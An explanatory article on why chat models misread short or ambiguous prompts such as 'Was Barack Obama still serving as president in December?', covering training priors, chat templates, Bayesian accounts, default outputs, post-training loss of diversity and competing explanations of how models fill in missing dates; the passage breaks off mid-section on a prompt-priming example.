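# Why chat models misread short or ambiguous prompts: training priors, context, and how the failures are measured

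## How a chat model turns a prompt into a reply

A chat model is a computer program that answers messages written in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most everyday questions as a well-informed person would, but they answer some short ones in ways that hardly any person would. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a 2025 blog post, gives four examples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April of that year. The model was told to answer each question with one word or a name. It answered "Yes" to the question in the title and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. It gave "Enslaved" as the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, and "Adolf Hitler" as the ruler of Germany on the 7th of December.

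A person who hears a month without a year usually assumes it means the most recent one. GPT-4.1 evidently did something else, and chance doesn't explain its answers, since it usually gave them a probability close to 100%. This section explains what that probability measures and where it comes from.

### Tokens, training and the text a model can read

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow a given text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for": "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The program picks one token and appends it to the text, where it becomes part of the input for the next prediction. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

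The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The penalty doesn't measure whether the text is true or what its writer meant. The model does well by matching what people write after a given run of words, and it learns facts about flowers, square roots and Virginia Woolf because they improve its predictions.

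After pretraining, a network only continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Then they show it pairs of candidate replies to the same request, one marked as better, and a reward-based algorithm makes the better kind more probable. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model still works by continuing text, but post-training changes which continuations are probable. Either pretraining or post-training may contribute to an odd reply.

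A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains that a chat template joins the messages and inserts hidden markers to show which text is system prompt, user message and assistant reply. The markers differ between models, even between two built from the same pretrained network, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

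The system prompt is text that the service's operator places before anything the user types. It can be long (Claude Opus 4's runs to 1,700 words), and the user normally does not see it. In the guide's example, the system prompt sets up a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, used the pirate dialect set by the system prompt to give a fact from its training, that humans cannot eat helicopters. GPT-4.1 had no system prompt when it answered the December questions, so it was not given the date.

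How the program picks a token is a separate setting. The network produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the word "all" in the textbook example has its 0.44. At 0.5 it rises to 0.59 and at 0.1 to 0.95, while at 100 the four candidates are level at 0.25. Near zero the program takes the top token every time, and the same prompt then yields the same text. At ordinary temperatures it draws at random according to the probabilities, so that two runs can differ; each reply is one sample.

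A word with a probability of 0.44 at the normal setting appears in nearly every sample at a temperature of 0.1, so repetition across transcripts does not by itself show that a word is highly probable at the normal setting. The figures for GPT-4.1 are better evidence because they are probabilities rather than counts of replies.

### Prior, context and reading

The context is everything the model can read when it replies: the system prompt, earlier turns, the user's message and whatever it has written of the reply so far. The prior is what the model tends to say or assume because of its training, before the context shifts it. The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted in Willison (2023), illustrated the difference with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. After "Mary had a", GPT-3 usually wrote "little lamb", presumably because its training text contained the nursery rhyme thousands of times. After "In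 the hospital, Mary had a", the same model wrote things like "baby" or "series of tests", because the three added words outweighed that habit.

(Nobody can observe a prior quite on its own, since a chat model always has some context, if only the template's markers. What an experimenter can do is change the context and see which habits give way.)

An ambiguous prompt has several readings, a reading being one possible interpretation of it. If $x$ is the prompt together with the rest of the context, $y$ a reply and $z$ a reading, then

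$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(y \mid x, z)$, is the probability the reply would have if $z$ were the only reading. The second factor, $p(z \mid x)$, is the weight of that reading given the context. The weights add up to one across all readings, so the probability of a reply is a weighted average of its probabilities under each reading.

Suppose the Obama question has only two readings, "last December" and "some December during his presidency". A model that knows the facts would almost never answer "Yes" under the first reading and would almost always answer "Yes" under the second, so the probability of "Yes" is roughly the weight the model gives the second reading. If GPT-4.1 puts close to 100% on "Yes", it gives almost no weight to the first reading, which is the one a person would choose.

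Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, splits the weights further. For two readings,

$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)} \times \frac{p(x \mid z_1)}{p(x \mid z_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. It is multiplied by the second, the evidence, which is how much more probable these exact words would be if the writer had meant $z_1$ rather than $z_2$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Mary had a" the rhyme is 50 times as probable as an ordinary sentence about someone called Mary, and that "In the hospital" is 1,000 times as likely to precede those words in an ordinary sentence as in the rhyme. The odds on the rhyme then fall from 50:1 to 1:20, and its probability falls from 98% to about 5%. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, where zero means equally likely), the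 multiplication becomes addition: 3.9 + (−6.9) = −3.0.

A short prompt rarely contains a phrase as informative as "In the hospital". When its words fit both readings about equally well, the evidence ratio is near one, so the odds stay close to the prior odds. We should therefore expect training habits to show in replies to short prompts.

### How literally to take the formula

The weighted sum holds algebraically for any probabilities, so it doesn't show that a model adjusts those weights in response to evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Tests of that stronger claim have had mixed results.

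In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as an encyclopedia biography, and that a model must infer it from the words so far to predict the next ones well. Examples in a prompt then act as evidence about the concept. With $n$ examples, the probability of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks roughly like $\exp(-cn)$ for some positive $c$.

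They proved this under fairly strong assumptions. The training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that step between unseen states and emit a token at each step), the predictor has learned their distribution exactly, and the right concept differs enough from the others. Their experiments used a small synthetic dataset with the same structure. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, this does not prove a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. A one-line question about mammoths also differs greatly from a prompt with an unlimited supply of examples, and calling its possible readings "concepts" is an analogy.

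The Bayesian analogy fits some real behaviour very well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions. They modelled the log-odds of an answer consistent with the persona as prior log-odds plus evidence, and also accounted for direct changes to the network's internal activity. On data held out from the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. However, they fitted averages over many prompts instead of single replies, and they let the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, which would not happen in a textbook Bayesian model that treats the examples as independent. They also leave open how the network produces these probabilities.

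Stricter tests have gone against the claim that chat models literally perform Bayesian inference. If a Bayesian model invents a few more data points after seeing some data, its prediction should not change on average, because the invented points contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran synthetic tests of this on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found cases in which predictions held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones. However, Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, reports that small transformers (the network design behind nearly all chat models) reproduce exact Bayesian answers to within about a thousandth of a bit on purpose-built tasks. This suggests that the design can support the calculation, but not that general-purpose chat models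 carry it out.

In the newest evidence, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested five open models on a game of twenty questions about animals and on the classification of fictional proteins, for which they supplied all the relevant probabilities. Without written reasoning, every model ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that support it came close to the exact calculation on the simpler protein task. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the weighted sum, because they measure whether a model can work out probabilities when asked. A model could be poor at that while its choice of next word still followed something like Bayes' rule, or the reverse. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, attributes the conflicting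 results partly to the mixed nature of training text and partly to how experimenters write their prompts.

The formula is therefore best used as a summary of behaviour. It separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt, and it helps predict which way an added word will push the reply. It does not show that the network stores a list of readings and multiplies their weights.

### Extrapolation from training, as the context directs

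Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give a looser, non-mathematical account in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They propose that models extrapolate from priors acquired in training, and that the context determines which priors they use. They call this context-directed extrapolation and contrast it with two rival views.

Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in any body of text must be 11, so the model has picked up from the two examples that this kind of addition adds one more. This example is meant to counter the rival view that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings together statistically likely words. The example of Mary in the hospital makes the same point with a phrase instead of a rule.

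The other rival view is that large models have developed advanced, general, human-like reasoning. Against this, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point to tasks that models fail when the wording is unfamiliar. In one set of block-stacking puzzles, GPT-4 solved at best 35.6%, against 78% for people, and when the experimenters swapped the usual words for unrelated ones, its success without a worked example dropped to zero. Newer results weaken this half of the argument. Filbry and colleagues used fictional proteins with invented names and freshly randomised probabilities, yet newer models with reasoning set up the calculation correctly. A defender could reply that Bayes' rule appears throughout the training text. But if every success counts as extrapolation and every failure as a shortage of relevant priors, it is hard to say what result would count against the extrapolation view.

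The claim about defaults still holds: when a prompt lacks the context to point a model to the right priors, the model falls back on whatever is broadly most typical of its training data. This is consistent with the December answers, but it doesn't predict which default a model will use. In the 2025 post, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, was more likely than GPT-4.1 to interpret the question as a person would.

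### What counts as a failure

In all these cases, the reply misses what an ordinary speaker would mean by the prompt. The weighted sum helps separate this failure from ignorance: a model that misreads puts too much weight $p(z \mid x)$ on the wrong reading, while one that lacks the knowledge has a bad $p(y \mid x, z)$ even with the right reading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered "Yes" about the mammoths. When challenged, it explained that the last known population survived on Wrangel Island until about 4,000 years ago, so the fact was available to the model but went unused in its first reply.

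A model can also refuse to answer. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was more likely than GPT-4.1 to return something like "Unclear" or "Year?". Such a reply may irritate a user who thought the question was clear, but it does not commit to a reading and so cannot mislead in the same way. Anyone counting misreadings should count these replies separately.

The standard is what an ordinary speaker would mean, and people do not always agree on that. One reader of the post took the "December" in its title to mean December 2016, after the election of Obama's successor and before the handover, which would make "Yes" correct. The mammoth question has no such defence, because hardly anybody would intend a reading that makes "Yes" true.

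## What a model writes when the prompt says almost nothing

If short prompts leave a model close to its training habits, those habits should be clearest when the prompt has no topic at all. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models 36 openers and recorded what the models wrote next. The openers came in six styles: conversational phrases ("Actually,"), bare punctuation (such as a single full stop), reasoning cues ("Let's think step by step."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?") and the beginnings of academic sentences ("This paper discusses").

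Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, so the opener was the entire input. The sixteen models came from four families with downloadable weights: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek. Each model wrote 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 samples. The temperature was 1.0 and top-p was 0.9, which limits each choice to the fewest top-ranked tokens that cover 90% of the probability. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled each sample by subject, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% that it could not label.

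### Topics, depth and loops

Most of the text was coherent, and it covered 123 reasonably common subjects, from law to cooking. The mix of subjects differed considerably between model families. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics another 24.6%, but together they made up only 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most common subject was literature, at only 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, compared with fewer than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions with answer options.

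The models also differed in how advanced their technical text was. Claude 4.5 Opus graded 31,732 samples on mathematics and programming. It rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming text as advanced or expert, compared with 56.4% for DeepSeek, 35.7% for Qwen and 27.6% for Llama. The grading instructions put any contest-style or interview-style problem in the expert tier, so GPT-OSS's score partly reflects how often it writes contest problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the text, the gaps were smaller, but it still rated GPT-OSS's the most advanced.

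Kwon and Zou counted a sample as looping if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. Overall, 6.8% of samples looped, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and over 96% of the loops continued until the sample reached its length limit. GPT-OSS mostly repeated short pieces of formatting, such as the marks around a block of code, while Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters. One Llama loop contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts, although many of the links in such loops were invalid.

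To test how much the results depended on the choice of openers, Kwon and Zou split the openers into halves, each with three from every style, and compared the resulting subjects. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the halves differed by only 0.06 on average. Style mattered more. Academic openers brought more medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming led after "Actually," and after punctuation. The percentages are therefore averages over this mix of openers, and another mix would shift them. Some of the output that GPT-OSS-120B labelled came from its own model family, so Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled 32,768 samples. All three models chose the same subject for 63% of them. They often disagreed over neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology, but each put more than half of GPT-OSS's output under programming or mathematics.

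### A blank message inside the template

The same openers have a very different effect inside a chat template. When Kwon and Zou sent "Let's think step by step." as a user's message, models often replied with a short question such as "What would you like to think through step by step?"

The chat template is also context, and here it is more informative than the opener, because the model learned in post-training what usually follows the template's markers. On its own, "Actually," could come from a novel, a forum post or a sermon, but the template shifts nearly all the probability to text an assistant would write to a user. When the user has asked for nothing, that is usually an offer of help.

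The evidence here on completely blank messages is anecdotal. In *Engage with ChatGPT Without Any Inquiry*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that GPT-3.5 normally pointed out that the message was empty and asked how it could help. After many attempts at temperature 0.9, it replied "Certainly!" and listed brands that had used storytelling in their marketing. Another thread, *What happens when you send a blank context window?* (2025), describes a developer who accidentally called GPT-4.1 with no user message, only a system prompt reading "LUCID SYSTEM 3D CONTEXT WINDOW". Three calls returned an email to an employer about onboarding forms, a plan for marketing software and a comparison of two electric trucks. About eleven hours later, the same input produced "Sure! How can I assist you today?"

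The developer suspected that the replies belonged to some other customer. Another forum member offered random sampling as a simpler explanation. If the first word drawn happens to be "Absolutely", the most likely continuation is an answer, and an answer needs a topic. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the threads how often it happens, because one user kept pressing the button until an odd reply appeared and the other posted because they had already received one.

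### How post-training narrows open-ended replies

Even a request with a topic may have thousands of acceptable replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at the same temperature and top-p as Kwon and Zou. They compared the replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Two texts with nearly the same content score close to 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced identical mottos.

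These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good replies to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of replies, which they offer as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with random pairs implied.

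They also re-counted the replies in the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In the original data, 90.2% of replies used a river, and 3.3% contained the "weaver" that Jiang and colleagues had named as the second cluster. Among 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. Nobody knows whether people would write more varied metaphors, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

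*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't identify the cause of the sameness. Identifying it requires comparing a model before and after post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, scoring the diversity of its poems as 100% minus their average similarity. The pretrained network scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example replies, then to 10.8% after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

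Their explanation concerns the people who judge the pairs. Raters tend to like familiar text, so the reward $r$ for a reply contains a bonus for being typical:

$$r = q + \alpha \log p_0$$

Here $q$ is the reply's real quality, $p_0$ is the probability that the pretrained network assigns to the reply, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias (the full version adds a noise term). To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical reply got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained network they used to measure typicality.

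Training of this kind maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the pretrained probabilities. Without the bias, ideal training would multiply each $p_0$ by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescale the results to add up to one. The bias contributes a further factor of $p_0^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\gamma$ standing for $1 + \alpha/\beta$, the reply's new probability $p_1$ is therefore

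$$p_1 \propto p_0^{\gamma}\, e^{q/\beta}$$

Among replies of equal quality the exponential is constant, and only the power $\gamma$ matters. Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same operation as setting the temperature to $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, $\gamma$ would be 2, and post-training would act like a temperature of 0.5. (The measured $\alpha$ can't go straight into the formula, because it rests on typicality per token instead of the probability of the whole reply.)

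The mechanism is plausible, but it can't fully explain even Tulu's results, because the larger drop, from 45.4% to 20.8%, came in the stage that uses example replies and no preference pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the training examples matter a great deal at this stage. They followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data, across 15 tasks with 16 replies per prompt. The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

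| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from example replies | Change from preference pairs | Change from reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The example replies for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader set of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the Think model after its first stage. Other results also indicate that the training stage alone doesn't determine how varied a model's replies are. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example replies preserved diversity and preference training removed it, leaving 40% to 79% of the questions in one test with essentially one answer each. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion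 in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can even leave a model's replies more varied than its target.

Less diversity isn't always worse. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop came from wrong answers disappearing and how much from correct answers becoming more alike. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the drop on a set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their diversity, yet a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Narrowing is harmful when the answers cluster around a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most frequent answer out of 16 was used than when it answered once. If a model's default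 reading of a prompt is wrong, asking it again may well produce the same mistake.

The alternatives survive post-training, at least in part. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt requests several replies with a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". It raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and on Tulu 3 it recovered about two thirds of the pretrained network's diversity. Requesting several replies may matter more than requesting probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, though the probabilities helped more for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well without probabilities. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers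 to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2% with a version that asked for probabilities.

Rewording the prompt also reduces repetition somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

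### From default output back to training data

A model's defaults may reflect its training data. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them, and that mathematics and programming rank high across models for a similar reason. Both guesses are reasonable, but testing them requires the training data, which few developers publish.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five plain prompts, such as "Write a story". At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in published novels, 4.0 in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and 52.7 in the stories used for its post-training.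 Only 3,053 of those 78,958 post-training stories, or just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words.

An estimate of the training data based on the output would therefore have been wrong by a factor of dozens or hundreds. The words were more common in the later stages of post-training (3.0% of stories among the example replies, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in reinforcement learning), so these stages are likely causes. But Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories, and they only speculate that post-training favours the most harmless ones. Their result also fits poorly with a pure typicality account, in which post-training amplifies whatever was already most probable. It doesn't refute that account, because a name can be rare across a corpus and still be probable after "Write a story".

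*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that em dash use differs greatly between models from different developers, which would be surprising if it simply reflected the web text those models share. The wording of a request can also affect how closely a model's answers match its training data. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the average over ten trials came close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of web text used as a stand-in for the training data.

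A model's default output also doesn't measure its ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of Kwon and Zou's samples, but it isn't necessarily worse than the other model families on legal tests.

Removing the template doesn't remove the effects of post-training. All sixteen models had been through post-training, and stock assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the looping samples from Qwen and GPT-OSS, even though there was no user to help. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary by the company where both researchers work, nevertheless describes the method as a glimpse of the model "before alignment and prompting take over".

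The method measures a post-trained network running outside the format used in its post-training. An experimenter who wants to learn about the pretrained prior would do better to sample the pretrained network itself, where the developer has released it. Learning what a user will see requires keeping the template and any system prompt in place. The mammoth question reached GPT-4.1 as a chat message, so the relevant prior is the one that operates inside the template.

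## How a model fills in a missing date

The phrase "in December" gives a month but not a year. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models put events in order, calls such expressions partial anchors because they name something that recurs (a weekday, a month, a time of day) without specifying which occurrence the speaker means. English speakers usually work that out from the tense and the circumstances. A commenter under *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* gave three examples: "What are we doing in December?" is about this year, "What are we doing in January?" is about next year, and "What did we do in December?" is about last year.

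The comments also mention cases where people don't choose the nearest date. A question about who attacked America on September 11th is about 2001, however long ago that was, and one about an attempt on the Houses of Parliament on 5 November is about 1605. Each event belongs to a single year, and each date is famous in its own right. GPT-4.1 seems to treat ordinary months the same way. According to the 2025 post, any month produces the odd answers, and the model answers "Yes" for George Washington as it does for Obama.

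GPT-4.1 could have avoided these answers without knowing today's date. Obama left office in January 2017, and the model came out in April 2025, after training on years of text about his successors. The correct answer is "No" for any recent December, so the model only needed to assume that the question was about one.

The models also differed, though the post's writer ran few systematic tests. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-4.1, and GPT-5, with reasoning set to the minimum, gave the human answer least often of the three. Versions of Claude and Gemini also failed on some of the questions. If this ranking of the OpenAI models is right, the problem got worse from one to the next, and a good explanation should account for that as well as for the answers themselves.

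### When the topic supplies the period

When asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "Yes" a probability of 100%. When the date was changed to the 12th, the probability fell to 20%. If the 100% was rounded from at least 99.5%, the five-day change cut the odds on "Yes" from at least 199:1 to 1:4, a factor of roughly 800 or more.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The post suggests that the model either guesses that the user means 1941 and forgot to say so, or has simply learned to connect the date with the Second World War. The post's figures don't show which is right, but in both cases the date itself is a cue to the year, much as September 11th is for a person.

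GPT-5, by contrast, gave "Yes" about 50% on both the 7th and the 12th, and much less on the 4th. Pearl Harbor alone would not explain the equal figures for the 7th and the 12th. The post reports no other days for GPT-5, so the reason for the drop on the 4th is unclear.

The Alabama question shows that the topic can influence the date a model fills in even without a famous date. GPT-4.1's one-word answer, "Enslaved", places that June before the end of slavery in 1865. When the model could use a whole sentence, it wrote about segregation and the Jim Crow laws, which belong to a later period. In terms of the weighted sum, several old periods therefore shared the weight, and the answer format affected which of them had the most. The recent June got almost no weight in either format.

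(The sentences are at least open about the period. They still mislead, because "In June, during the era of segregation" suggests that June was somehow special.)

The post's writer then requested pictures of the social status of Black people in Louisiana and in Michigan, again in June, and took the results as a hint that mentioning Louisiana leads a model to assume a date around 1950, while mentioning Michigan doesn't. A pair of pictures is weak evidence, but it fits the text answers. When a topic comes up mostly in connection with one period, the model tends to assume that period.

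### "In December" as "in some December"

Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its "Yes" about mammoths differently. The reasoning began with the observation that the phrasing leaned towards a specific year, but then treated the question as whether the species "generally overlapped with December". Mammoths had lived through many Decembers, so the model answered "Yes". When the user challenged this interpretation, the model offered a second one, that the question was whether a mammoth was alive in the final December before the species died out. It never mentioned the most recent December.

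This amounts to reading "in December" as "in at least one December", which logicians call an existential statement. It is true of anything that has lasted through a December. The 2025 post speculates that training on mathematics and code makes models more inclined to read questions this way. Such training has grown, which could explain why newer models do worse, but the post doesn't test the idea.

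The Germany figures count against the idea that GPT-4.1 only checks whether there was a year in which the Nazis held power on the given date. The Nazis ruled from 1933 to 1945, so they held power on both the 7th and the 12th of December in the same twelve years. A model that made only this check would answer "Yes" both times, but GPT-4.1 dropped to 20%.

The existential reading may still explain Gemini's answer. Gemini's written reasoning agrees with the answer, and it repeated the interpretation when the user questioned it, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer. An explanation for one model's wrong word may not apply to another model that gives the same word.

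### Exam questions and one-word answers

Another explanation is that the model answers as if the question came from a test, where the exam paper would have supplied the missing context. A commenter pointed out that anyone who knew that "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" came from a US history exam would sensibly answer Hitler. According to this explanation, developers train newer models heavily on questions that a program can mark automatically, and a demand for a one-word answer makes a question look like one of those.

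GPT-5's reasoning about the Alabama question, which the same commenter posted, supports this. It includes guesses that "June" might refer to the census of 1 June 1860, which counted people as free or enslaved, and that the question might come from a trivia dataset or a crossword. The reasoning also describes the question as ambiguous, but GPT-5's final answer was "enslaved".

This account has the advantage of predicting that the problem grows with each generation of models, provided that the share of automatically marked training grew between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is the commenter's guess. Gemini's reasoning contains references to possible tricks but none to an exam.

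Casual wording tests the exam explanation fairly directly, because hardly any exam contains slang. In 2025, a ChatGPT user tried a slang version of the mammoth question, "No cap, were mammoths still alive in December?", where "no cap" means roughly "honestly". GPT-4 replied that if "December" meant one in the last few thousand years, then surprisingly, yes. The reply didn't mention last December, though there was room to. This is a single reply from a different model, so it doesn't rule out the exam explanation for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, but it shows that the wrong reading can occur when the prompt doesn't resemble an exam question.

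The same exchange is evidence against the idea that a one-word limit prevents the models from asking which December the user means. GPT-4 also said "Yes" without the limit, and explained that mammoths lived in regions where December was part of their natural environment. GPT-4.1 kept the historical reading when it answered in full sentences about Alabama, and GPT-5 sometimes asked for clarification in one word, "Year?". The limit makes the mistake harder to notice, and training that rewards guessing makes models more likely to guess than to ask, but neither explains why they so often guess the historical reading.

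### Mammoths and Wrangel Island

The user who tried the slang version had a more specific theory about mammoths. GPT-4 correctly answered "No" about nine other extinct animals, from *Dickinsonia*, which disappeared more than 500 million years ago, to the Japanese otter, last officially sighted in 1979. Changing the month to March made no difference.

If a missing year were enough to cause the mistake, GPT-4 should have answered "Yes" for the other animals too. Steller's sea cow, for example, lived through many Decembers before it died out in 1768. This counts against the existential reading for GPT-4, as the Germany figures do for GPT-4.1, and suggests that the mistake depends on something about mammoths that isn't true of sea cows.

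The proposed difference is publicity. A Google News search for mammoths and Wrangel Island, off the Siberian coast, returned more than 100 results, many of them about how surprisingly late mammoths survived there. Discover Magazine's *Will Woolly Mammoths Ever Make a Comeback?* similarly says that, on the scale of human evolution, "woolly mammoths might as well have vanished yesterday". A model trained on many versions of this story would plausibly continue "mammoths still alive" with something affirmative.

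To test the idea, the user asked GPT-4 whether *mainland* mammoths were still alive in December. It answered "No".

The theory is attractive, but the evidence has several gaps. The user says the prompts about the other animals concerned "last December" but doesn't quote them. If they contained the word "last", that alone would explain the "No". Adding "mainland" excludes Wrangel Island, but it also makes the question more specific and could change how the model reads it for reasons unrelated to news coverage.

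The contrast in publicity is also imperfect, because mainland mammoths had a "still alive" story of their own. Mental Floss' *How Mammoth Poop Is Changing What We Know About Their Extinction* describes a much-publicised paper in *Nature* that claimed mammoths in North America and Eurasia also survived much later than scientists had thought. The Wrangel Island story may be far more common in the training text, but a count of news results can't establish that.

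A fairer test would ask identically worded questions about several animals with similar stories of late survival and several without. The user searched for such stories about some of the other animals and found weaker ones. For example, those on steppe bison concerned living relatives, and the late survival of elephant birds had long been known. This supports the theory slightly, but the user searched after seeing the answers.

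Even if the theory is right, it explains only part of the pattern. The many articles from 2009 to 2017 that describe Obama as president could explain the "Yes" for him without any surprising survival, since most of them don't repeat the year in every sentence. Popularity could give more weight to the historical reading, or it could make "Yes" a likely next word after "mammoths still alive" whatever the reading. None of these tests separates the two effects.

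### Venus and Ceres

The user also tried to create a similar bias on purpose, this time with text in the prompt. The user asked GPT-4 to name in one word the god an ancient Roman should ask for help with fertility and motherly relations: Apollo, Vulcan, Ceres, Cupid or Venus. It chose Ceres.

The user then added a few sentences before the same question, describing the writer as a NASA employee who had worked on the Magellan orbiter and on the DAVINCI+ and VERITAS missions, and who liked the second planet from the sun best. The user reports that GPT-4 then chose Venus every time, but doesn't say how many times they tried it.

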